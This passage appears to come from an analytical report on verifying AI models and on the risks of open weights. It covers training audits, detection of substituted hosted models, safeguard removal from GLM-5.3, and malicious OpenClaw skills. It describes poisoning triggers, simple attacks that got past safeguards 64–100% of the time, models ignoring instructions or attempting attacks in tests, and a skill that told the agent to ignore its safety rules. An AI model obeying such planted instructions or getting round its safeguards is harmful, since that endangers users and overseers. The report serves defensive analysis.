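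If the weights differ, the two sides can find where the disagreement began by comparing hashes of the weights that both saved at regular points in training. They start with the hashes from halfway through. If those match, the disagreement began in the second half, and otherwise it began in the first. They keep halving the remaining stretch until they find the first mismatch, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million saved hashes. A judge then needs to repeat only the short stretch of training between the last match and the first mismatch.

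The method gave exact matches across the three GPU types for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2–1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3–1.7 times as long. A dishonest trainer could record false rounding choices, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would only let the trainer choose among slight variants of honestly trained models. They think the trainer could not plant a particular backdoor this way, but they want more research.

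### A model that anyone can audit

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn, a company building a market for computing power, applied the same idea to a much larger language model, OPEN-1B, which has 1.6 billion weights. They wrote software that makes every kind of chip add numbers in the same order and round them the same way, so they did not need to record rounding choices. Gensyn published the data, the code, a hash for each training step and a saved copy of the weights from every hundredth step. Anyone with a suitable home computer can repeat a step and compare the result with the published hash. If Gensyn had used secret data in a step, repeating that step with the published data would produce a different hash.

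No single home computer could repeat the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check some steps. The model learned from 400 billion tokens, about 4.7 million at a time, which makes roughly 85,000 steps. Suppose secret data affected 50 of them. The chance that n randomly chosen checks include at least one affected step is

1 − (1 − 50/85,000)^n

Volunteers would have about a 44% chance of catching the secret data with 1,000 checks and a 95% chance with 5,000. If the data affected only one step, they would have to check nearly every step to have a 95% chance. As with open-source code, the protection depends on how many people check.

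The training ran at about a fifth of the usual speed. Partly for this reason, OPEN-1B was trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model of similar size, and it scores worse on benchmarks. The software that makes the chips produce the same results is proprietary, so for now auditors rely on Gensyn's own product to check its model.

Even a complete audit would show only that the published data went into the model. If that data contained a backdoor, every step would still match its published hash.

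### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A developer could in principle use one to prove that a certain dataset and training program produced its weights, while keeping all three private. Users would not have to trust an auditor, and they could check the proof quickly.

But producing such a proof takes a lot of computing. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image model. At that rate, proving a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B's would take more than two years, even for the small model.

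*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) limits the task to fine-tuning, which means adapting an existing model with a relatively small amount of extra training. In the less demanding of two settings, each training step took about 17 seconds to prove, and a laptop could check the proof in 8 milliseconds. Proving ten thousand steps would take about 47 hours. Northgate could use a proof like this to show how it had adapted its model, but not where the original weights came from.

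Liang and colleagues propose proving a model's test score rather than its training. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the private weights without revealing them. An auditor chooses the test material only after that, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit it. The developer then runs the test and proves that the committed weights earned the reported score. In a prototype that covered the main operations of a language model, the proof took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This would be most useful for closed models, since anyone can rerun a test on an open one.

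### Attested training

Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents are hidden even from the machine's operating system. A developer can train the model there and publish a signed record of the training.

1. When the training program starts, the hardware computes a hash of the program.
2. The program hashes the training data it uses and the weights it produces.
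3. The hardware signs a report containing these hashes, using a key that its manufacturer has certified.
4. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hashes with the published code, data and weights.

Training data often doesn't fit in the protected memory, so the program has to read it from an ordinary disk, where somebody could replace a document after the program has hashed it. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) therefore hashes each document, together with its position in the dataset, when the program uses it. Training programs usually read documents in random order, so *PAL\*M* combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on their order.

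Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, in about seven hours on Intel and Nvidia hardware. Their measurements added at most 5.6% to the training time, and at most 2.3% when they fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights. These figures exclude any slowdown from the protected environment itself. They used a single GPU and left training across many machines, which large models require, to future work.

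Zingg and colleagues point out that this method moves trust from the developer to the hardware maker. That may suit Northgate, since Intel has no obvious interest in what a model says about loans. But the user must also trust that nobody has broken the protection. Chantasantitam and colleagues do not consider attacks by someone who can physically tamper with the chips, as a dishonest developer with its own data centre could. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one GPU could destroy the whole guarantee.

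### Does the public need open data to check training?

*Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, an undated blog post by flyingpenguin, replies to a security company's argument that outsiders cannot audit models. The defence against Ken Thompson's corrupted compiler was to compile the same source independently and compare the results. The post argues that the AI equivalent is retraining from attested data, which is possible "ONLY where weights and data are open".

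The general public needs open data to fully check how a model was trained. Volunteers can repeat OPEN-1B's training steps only because Gensyn published the data. Attested training also requires open data, because people need the data, code and weights to compare with the signed hashes. From the hash of a secret dataset, they could learn only that the developer had used some fixed collection of documents. For almost all existing models, though, open data is not enough, because their developers did not train them in a way that others can repeat or verify.

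Independent auditing is possible with closed weights, contrary to the post's claim, because a developer can show its data and weights to an auditor in confidence. The public then has to trust the auditor, who will find it just as hard to confirm that the weights were trained on that data.

### What outsiders can learn from open data

Open data is most useful to people willing to assume the developer is honest. Even honest developers make mistakes, and outsiders can find some of them.

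One use is to trace a model's answers. Ai2, the American institute that makes the OLMo models, offers OLMoTrace, a tool that highlights phrases in a reply that also appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. If Northgate's assistant ran on OLMo and told Leila that she could repay 10% of her loan each year without a fee, an engineer might find the same sentence in another lender's leaflet. The match would be a useful clue but wouldn't prove that the leaflet caused the answer, because the same wording may appear in many training documents. The model can also make a mistake in words that no document contains.

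Open data also lets outsiders correct inflated test scores. Suppose a model scores 73% on a test of 1,000 questions, and outsiders find 100 of them in its training data. If the model got all 100 right, it scored 70% on the other 900, which is a fairer estimate of its ability. A search for exact wording will miss translated or rephrased questions, so some of the 900 may have been in the training data too.

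Researchers and regulators can also check where the training text came from. The developers of Apertus, the Swiss model, say they left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, and anyone can search the published data for such sites. They also say they used a training method that makes the model less likely to repeat training documents word for word. Outsiders can find that method in the code but cannot confirm that the developers ran that code. Apertus was also trained on text generated by other models, and people can read this text without knowing what those models were trained on.

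Published data doesn't always stay available. Some developers publish only a list of web addresses, and the pages behind them can change or disappear. The books in RedPajama, an open dataset, are no longer available because of reported copyright infringement. Developers also have a reason not to publish, since copyright holders can search open data for their own work and use what they find as evidence in court. Zingg and colleagues report that this risk has led some developers to release less.

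They conclude that open data and weights do not meaningfully help people detect poisoned models. That seems slightly too strong, since anyone who searches Apertus's data can find the conversations that link a trigger to German replies. But a careful attacker would hide the link better.

Zingg and colleagues suggest a way to make poisoning harder. A developer could publish the hash of a large collection of documents, then use a public source of random numbers to choose which documents to train on and in what order. A dishonest developer would have to plant more poisoned documents to be sure enough were chosen, and outsiders would have more chances to find one. The developer would still have to prove it had trained the model on the chosen documents.

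### Checking a downloaded file

Northgate can check that its copy of the weights matches the developer's release by comparing hashes. This is harder if the bank uses a quantised version, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. A quantised file has a different hash, and someone other than the developer may have made it.

Unlike training, quantisation can give the same result every time, so an outsider may be able to quantise the original weights again and compare the files. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) recommends ordinary hash checks for steps like this, and some form of attestation for training. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) reports that researchers have tested whether they can recreate published quantised files bit for bit. It also cites research showing that an attacker can prepare a model so that quantising it triggers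 malicious behaviour. Northgate should therefore test the quantised version it will use, even if the original passed every test.

### Testing a hosted model

Many companies rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting provider. A provider can save money by quantising the model or using a cheaper one, and its customers see only the answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each because the answers vary. The tester then computes

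D = S(provider, provider) + S(trusted, trusted) − 2 × S(provider, trusted)

Here S is the average similarity between pairs of answers, one from each source named in the brackets. If both sources run the same model, their answers should resemble each other as much as answers from a single source do, and D should be close to zero. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model about 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from those produced by Meta's published weights.

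A difference does not prove fraud. *DiFR* (2025) compared several providers of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy and found that some matched it much more closely than others. A large difference could mean that the provider had quantised the model heavily, or just that it had used a different template for formatting conversations.

A provider can also cheat on only some requests. If it uses a cheaper model for a tenth of them, the expected value of D falls to a hundredth of what it would be if it used that model for all of them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) found that tests based on answers alone were unreliable against partial substitution and quantised models.

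Two methods from 2026 look for occasional odd answers, which an average can hide. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, assumes that honest differences in settings shift all of a provider's answers a little, while a substitute model produces a few answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. It reports detecting low rates of substitution with few queries and few false alarms. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese company Tencent, repeats short prompts many times to measure the typical difference and uses long answers to catch rare, large differences.

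A model's developer can also help users check it. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, publishes a set of tests called Kimi Vendor Verifier for checking the copies that other companies host.

Open weights make this check easier, because anyone who can run the model can produce trusted answers for comparison. With a closed model, users can compare answers only with those from the developer's own service, which may change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer cheap access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. It found that their performance differed significantly from that of the official services, and used several kinds of evidence to judge which models the shadow APIs were running.

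### Services that prove what they run

A provider can also run a model inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware signs a report on the software it has loaded, and a customer's device can check this report before sending any data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how recent systems extend this protection from the main processor to the GPUs that do most of the computation.

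Attested inference is much more practical than attested training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites tests in which protecting the connection between processor and GPU slowed a Llama model with 8 billion weights by less than 7% and barely slowed one with 70 billion. Chantasantitam and colleagues also produced signed records of the model's answers. This added 4–11% to the time for a 50-question session, mostly from hashing the model.

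Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes a log of the software that its servers may run and lets researchers inspect that software. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software in the log can read it. Users still have to trust Apple, which designs the phones, the servers and their chips, but Apple could not easily switch to secret software without someone noticing.

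Attestation doesn't require public weights, because a signed hash can show that a service is still using the same file as before. A closed provider could therefore prove that it had not swapped its model, though outsiders would learn nothing about how it had trained the model. Cai and colleagues consider attestation a promising way to address model substitution, if providers are willing to adopt it.

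Northgate could offer something similar, but Leila would need an app to check the signed report because her browser wouldn't do it. If she didn't trust Northgate to write the app, she would need one from someone other than the bank. The report would also have to cover the system prompt, which tells the assistant to mention the premium account. If Northgate published only the prompt's hash, Leila could tell that the bank hadn't changed the instructions, but she couldn't read them.

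## What control is given up when weights are published?

Suppose Northgate runs every check it can and settles on a good open-weight model. A fraudster who wants to deceive another bank's customers can download the same file. He doesn't care whether anyone has examined it, and the developer gave up most of its means of stopping him when it published the weights.

### What the provider of a closed model can do

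If the fraudster uses a closed model instead, all his requests pass through the provider's computers. The provider can notice that one account has asked for 3,000 messages about a frozen bank card, block the replies and close the account. The fraudster can open another, but that takes time and money. If the model helps criminals in general, the provider can quickly change it for everyone or withdraw it, as OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

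| Control | Closed model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider can search requests for signs of abuse | The developer sees nothing of what happens on other people's machines |
| Account bans | The provider can shut out a customer | Nobody needs an account to run a copy |
| Output filters | The provider can block an answer before the customer sees it | The developer can publish a filter with the model, but users can switch it off |
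| Labels on AI-written text | The provider can add a hidden mark to every answer | Users can leave the mark out or train it away |
| Forced updates | Every customer gets the new version | Each user decides whether to install it |
| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as one-way, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published the framework in November 2026 with Z.ai, a Chinese company that makes open-weight models.

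Control of the model passes to whoever runs a copy. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organisations running GLM-5.2 have to supply their own access controls, logging and monitoring. This may suit Northgate, which can filter its assistant's answers and keep the version it tested for as long as it likes, but the fraudster has the same control over his copy and no reason to use it.

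Providers of closed models don't have complete control either. As Tse and colleagues point out, some let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and customers can use this to override its safeguards. A rival can also train its own model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. In July 2026, a White House official said that the Chinese company Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to make its open-weight model Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026).

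### Why a corrected model is not like a software patch

When OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed, a website could protect its visitors by installing the new version, whatever other websites did. An attacker gained nothing by keeping the old version on his own computer, because the attack worked only if the victim was running it.

Some faults in a model work the same way. If hidden instructions in an email can hijack Northgate's assistant, the developer can train a more resistant version. Northgate is safer once it switches, but getting people to switch is difficult. Tse and colleagues note that a closed model's host can fix it for all customers at once, while each maker of a product built on an open model must choose to adopt the fix. Anyone who has adapted the old model also has to adapt the new one.

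People who misuse a model control the copy that needs fixing, so they can decline the fix. Suppose 1,000 banks run a model that attackers can hijack, and 1,000 fraudsters use the same model to write scams. The developer then publishes a version that resists hijacking and refuses to write scams. If 90% of the banks install it, 100 remain exposed to hijacking, but all 1,000 fraudsters can keep using the old version.

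An old copy can also become more dangerous after release, because people can train it further or connect it to better tools. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess both the version they publish and the most harmful version that a well-resourced group could make from its weights. Once a model is public, most of what anyone can still do is protect its likely victims. For example, if a model is dangerous because it finds security holes in software, each hole that somebody repairs makes every copy a little less dangerous, including copies held by criminals.

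### Z.ai's delayed release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai announced a new model, GLM-5.3, but said it would keep the weights private for two more weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, Z.ai would test and strengthen its safeguards, and only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled settings. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks, but the company says in the model's documentation, *GLM-5.3*, that its ability developed "faster than we expected".

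Z.ai's figures show how far the model had come. The comparison with Anthropic's Mythos 5 is from a Reuters story by Baptista and Chen.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-building tasks completed within six hours, out of 869 (ExploitGym) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

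GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding security flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. Anthropic lets only vetted organisations use Mythos 5, which is its Fable 5 model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 to everyone, under a licence with almost no conditions on use.

*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three protections that Z.ai described: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai can screen and monitor use of its own service, but someone who downloads the weights gets only the training. NIST had already warned, in its summary of CAISI's tests of the previous model, GLM-5.2, that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well these resist cleverly worded prompts. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement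 that it would be unable to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3.

A researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying a release. A two-week delay may be enough to test safeguards, but it is a short time to fix the world's software. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Maintainers were already behind on the flaws Anthropic had reported to them in the spring.

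The weights spread quickly. The model's Hugging Face page later showed 410,074 downloads in a month and listed 37 quantised and three fine-tuned versions. Far fewer people may be running it, since automated systems often download the same file repeatedly. The model's 753 billion weights also take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each, much more than a home computer can hold in memory. Tse and colleagues think the cost of running and modifying the largest models limits the added danger mainly to groups with plenty of money and skill. But they point out that one such group could remove the safeguards and share the result with people who couldn't have done it themselves.

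### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In simulations, attackers using simple techniques got round the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but accepted that it can also help defenders.

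Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and benefits if customers or governments see free rivals as dangerous. The comparison with Claude also needs some care, because Anthropic can put filters around its own models, and the safeguards it tested may have included them. Such filters would never stay attached to a downloaded model.

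Testers without a rival product have also found reasons for concern. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body, found in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security research firm Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions. Kimi K3, which comes from a developer other than Z.ai, also had weak safeguards. They did not stop it from attempting to attack computer systems when CAISI and UK AISI tested it, according to NIST.

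Z.ai has since acknowledged, in a framework written with Concordia AI, that safety training is the only protection that still applies after release, and that a small number of harmful examples can undo it. The framework does not discuss the September findings, and it presents GLM-5.3 as a practical example of releasing a model in stages.

So by November at least four outside groups had examined GLM-5.3, and Northgate would know more about it than about most models. The bank might have good reason to trust it with questions about loans. But Leila is also exposed to every other copy, including one that a criminal might use to look for a way into the bank's website. What Northgate learns about the honesty or accuracy of its own copy doesn't protect her from that. Northgate might help by using its copy to search the website for security holes before the criminal does.

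### The case for open weights

Defence of this kind is one of the main arguments in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a statement that 32 companies and industry organisations issued on 24 July 2026, three weeks before Z.ai's announcement. They were responding to reports that some Trump administration officials wanted to limit the use of open models. The signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Meta, OpenAI, Cisco, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

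The statement concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". It accepts that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories still oppose a ban, for three reasons related to trust.

Supporters of open weights argue first that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models. When Hugging Face was recently investigating a security breach involving OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models stopped them from helping, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. A provider that blocks dangerous requests will sometimes block legitimate ones, because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing. Vetting solves this for organisations the provider approves, but a small charity or a volunteer who maintains a free software library may never get that approval. Even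 with equal access, attackers may still have an advantage, because they can exploit a vulnerability at once, while defenders have to write a patch and get people to install it.

The signatories also say that open weights let many teams examine a model, find its weaknesses and fix them. GLM-5.3 did receive this scrutiny from government institutes in two countries, a competitor and a security firm, which all published findings within about three months of the announcement. But a fix helps only the people who adopt it. These examiners can make the model safer for Northgate and warn the public about it, but they can't stop a fraudster from using the unfixed version.

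The third argument is that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. eWeek, citing Axios, reports that US officials restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos models and later allowed a limited return. A bank or hospital that depended on a closed model could lose it in the same way, whereas a downloaded copy would keep working. But popular open models create a similar problem. If thousands of products are built on one model, as Tse and colleagues observe, they all inherit its faults and may fail together, and nobody can repair them all at once.

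Many of the signatories stand to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Dell sells servers, Microsoft rents out computers, and Hugging Face distributes the files. The statement mentions more competition in cloud computing, chips, applications and services as a benefit. OpenAI's position is less simple, because it mostly sells closed models but has also released open ones. On 17 August, less than a month after the statement, its president Greg Brockman published a warning about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the state of the art, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Both sides have money at stake, so their motives are little help in judging who is right.

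Delaying the spread of dangerous models can be worthwhile even if it can't be prevented. A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping such models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should prepare for a world where anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Until then, a delay gives defenders time. In UK AISI's narrow hacking tests, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind a closed model of similar ability. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore get a few months to find and repair holes before similar abilities are available without the same safeguards. Whether that is enough depends on how fast people install the repairs.

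### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can try to keep harmful knowledge out of the weights by filtering the training data. Removing a safeguard can't restore knowledge the model never learned. Tse and colleagues call this filtering one of the most durable defences. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models that developers had tried to correct after training, and lost no ability on unrelated tasks.

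Hacking ability is probably hard to filter out of training data, because hacking is largely skilled programming applied to somebody else's system. To remove much of the ability, a developer might have to make the model worse at ordinary programming, which many customers want it for. Filtering may work better when the danger comes from specialised facts, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. Even then, a user can give the model the missing documents or connect it to a search engine that finds them. Tse and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities.

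Another limit of filtering the original training text is that it would not have prevented GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2. The two share a base model, so all the improvement came from later training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. To prevent it, the developer would also have to leave out some of the practice tasks, which would make the model less useful to defenders too.

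### Making safeguards harder to remove

Researchers are also trying to build tamper-resistant models, whose safeguards survive when somebody retrains or edits the weights. They aim to make removing the safeguards cost almost as much as training a new model.

Tse and colleagues report that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail when people modify a model in the usual ways. Methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model have often only hidden it, and a little further training on unrelated material can bring it back. Some tests of these defences have also made them look more durable than they were. A newer idea is to train a model so that a dangerous ability sits in a separate module, which the developer leaves out of the release, but so far researchers have shown this only in small models.

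Making safeguards expensive to remove would protect published weights less than the expense suggests, because the cost has to be paid only once. If removing a model's safeguards took $1 million worth of computing, few fraudsters could afford it, but a thousand of them could split the cost at $1,000 each or wait for someone else to publish the altered weights. In a closed service, each attacker has to get past the safeguards, and the provider can strengthen them after an attack.

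### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release postpones the irreversible step of publishing the weights. The developer first lets a few vetted testers use the model, then offers it through a service, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. The developer could also stop before full publication, for example by letting only approved researchers download the weights, although any one of them could leak the file.

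Tse and colleagues build their framework around this idea. They sort models into three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone strips the model's safeguards, and the developer may publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict the release or proceed in stages.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release and reassess the model.

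To assess a model's risk, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, the most dangerous things it can do, and how well society could cope. Testers should have full access to the weights and try to make the model as harmful as they can, because ordinary questioning shows only how it behaves with its safeguards in place. Since the developer cannot correct a mistake after publishing the weights, an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

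The developer should also ask how much the model adds to what people can already get. If a free model with the same abilities exists, releasing another does little extra harm. GLM-5.3 doesn't easily pass this test, since it scored 54.4% on turning flaws into working attacks and no other open model in Z.ai's comparison scored above 40.0%. Tse and colleagues also warn that a series of releases can greatly increase risk even if each one seems to add little.

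The framework treats the problem more carefully than most developers have, and notably, a company that publishes weights helped write it. Its main weakness is that it sets no numerical limits and relies on a "holistic judgment", which the developer will often make about its own product. It does not assign GLM-5.3 to a zone. It also allows the judgment to depend on how resilient a society is, but published weights become available everywhere at once, including in the countries least able to protect themselves.

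If testers move a model into the red zone after its release, the developer can warn people and ask hosting sites to take down their copies, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep using them.

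## Do users judge open AI systems well, and does teaching them help?

When a developer publishes an AI system, the people who run it take over many of the decisions that keep it safe. OpenClaw, an AI agent with public source code, shows how those decisions can go wrong. The programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it became very popular in late January 2026. It runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can read files, send emails, run commands and spend money.

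Only OpenClaw's agent software is open. It passes requests to a separate language model, and one of the defaults was Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus, according to *Agents Unleashed*, an article about the OpenClaw craze. Many of the agent's abilities also come from add-ons that strangers write. Someone who trusted the whole system because OpenClaw was "open source" was relying on parts that the label didn't cover.

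### Installations open to the internet

Users can control OpenClaw from a web page on their own computer. If that page is reachable from the internet, a stranger who gets past its password-like access token can give the agent orders. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted 21,639 reachable installations on 31 January, most of which still asked for a token. The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 and judged 63% of the installations it observed to be vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed system for classifying agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March, including at least 15,000 that attackers could take over by known methods. These counts come from different scans, so comparing them may exaggerate the growth.

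It is unclear how far users were to blame. Censys and GitLab, which publishes security advisories, describe OpenClaw as accepting only local connections by default, but Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard found the default setting accepted connections from any network. Different versions or ways of installing the program might explain the contradiction. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to cloud hosting, mistakes in setting up Docker (a tool for packaging programs) and some users' deliberate choice.

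One serious flaw was clearly the developers' mistake. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) explains that a user only had to click on a malicious link for OpenClaw to send its access token to an attacker, who could then run any program on the user's computer. The developers fixed this in the 29 January version. But most of the installations SecurityScorecard found were running older versions, so by then their owners could have protected themselves by updating.

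*Agents Unleashed* reports that many users bought or set aside a separate computer for the agent, to keep it away from their private files. Others connected it to their email, calendars and work systems.

### How many add-ons were malicious?

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are folders of instructions, sometimes with code. Users can get them from ClawHub, the agent's public marketplace. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious skill gets complete control of the agent's identity. Such a skill can therefore act through any account the user has connected.

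Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes the most common trick. A skill with an appealing purpose, such as summarising YouTube videos, had a professional-looking page that told users to install another program first. On a Mac, they had to copy a script into the command line. The script fetched malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers disguised the script, but the instruction to run it was in plain English, and the attack worked only if the user followed it.

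Audits differ on how common malicious skills were. Koi, a security company, checked every skill then on ClawHub and had a researcher confirm each finding. *ClawdPwned* judged skills against the OWASP LLM Top 10, a standard list of security risks in language-model applications. Unit 42 cites a count by Bitdefender, another security company.

| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
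| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 ("likely malicious") | 1.9% |
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | Just under 8% |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | Those it analysed in the first weeks | – | About 17% |

A single campaign was responsible for 335 of the first 341 malicious skills Koi identified. An audit would therefore get a much lower count if its method missed the trick that campaign used, or if ClawHub had already removed the campaign's skills. Audits also differ in what they count as malicious. For example, *ClawdPwned* included a skill that helps its user manipulate votes on Reddit, which mainly harms people other than the user.

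Automatic scanners disagree as well. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis that ran three scanners on 67,453 skills. Of the skills flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one scanner, and 0.69% by all three. Some skills that only one scanner flags may be harmless, but a user who runs one scanner and sees no warning still learns little about whether a skill is safe.

### What public code helped people find

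OpenClaw's own account, *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, argues that the program became safer so quickly because it was open. Between 10 January and 30 April, outsiders and maintainers filed 1,309 security reports. The project published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports marked critical, it closed 95. Some of the invalid reports only pointed out that the agent could run commands, which it is designed to do.

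People who could read the code also helped repair it. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, says its system found and helped fix 15 of the first 73 disclosed flaws. In September the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed another 24 flaws, two rated high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The developers fixed all that needed action.

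This is good evidence that public code attracted useful help, but it doesn't show that a closed agent would have become safer more slowly. OpenClaw is also not a typical open project, because OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Tencent gave it money, staff or tools. Even so, AISLE observed that millions of people were running it while very few were auditing it, which is the weakness of the many-eyes argument.

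A perfect review of OpenClaw's code would also have missed much of the harm. Users could not have learned from it that a skill published the day before was malicious, or that their own installation was open to the internet. The skills were public too, so Koi could check all of them, but by the time it did, attackers had already been able to reach users.

### What people go by when they can't read code

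OpenClaw received over 250,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, within four months of its launch. A star takes one click and doesn't mean anyone has read the code. Popularity may still be weak evidence of safety, because a popular project attracts more researchers, but for a skill on ClawHub it was hardly evidence at all.

Chang, Narajala and Habler, writing for the network company Cisco, tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" It secretly sent data to its author's server and contained instructions for the agent to ignore its safety rules. Someone had inflated its popularity until it ranked first on the marketplace. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the attackers behind the campaign that Koi found also faked download counts and ratings, so their skills appeared above legitimate ones.

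Checking who had published a skill didn't help much either. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish, and nobody verified publishers' identities. By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Before anyone found the malware, those accounts looked like any other new publisher's. Some later malicious skills posed as security scanners, so users trying to avoid malware might have installed it.

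The best-known figures on whether openness itself raises trust come from software developers. In *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey*, Geiger (2017) reports that 59% of respondents thought open-source software was generally more secure than closed software, 34% thought it about the same, and 7% thought it less secure. Only 31% thought it more stable and 35% easier to use, so the security figure doesn't simply reflect enthusiasm for everything open. But the studies of ordinary software give little support for such a widespread belief that open-source software is more secure.

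GitHub also asked what mattered to people when they decided whether to use an open-source program.

| What respondents wanted a project to have | Very or somewhat important |
|---|---|
| Active development | 93% |
| Responsive maintainers | 92% |
| An open-source licence | 89% |
| Widespread use | 63% |

A licence sets out what users may do with a program, but it is not evidence that the program is safe. Active development and responsive maintainers are better signs of safety, because somebody has to fix the security holes that people find. These signs can still mislead, as when Jia Tan spent two years as a helpful contributor to xz Utils before planting a backdoor in it.

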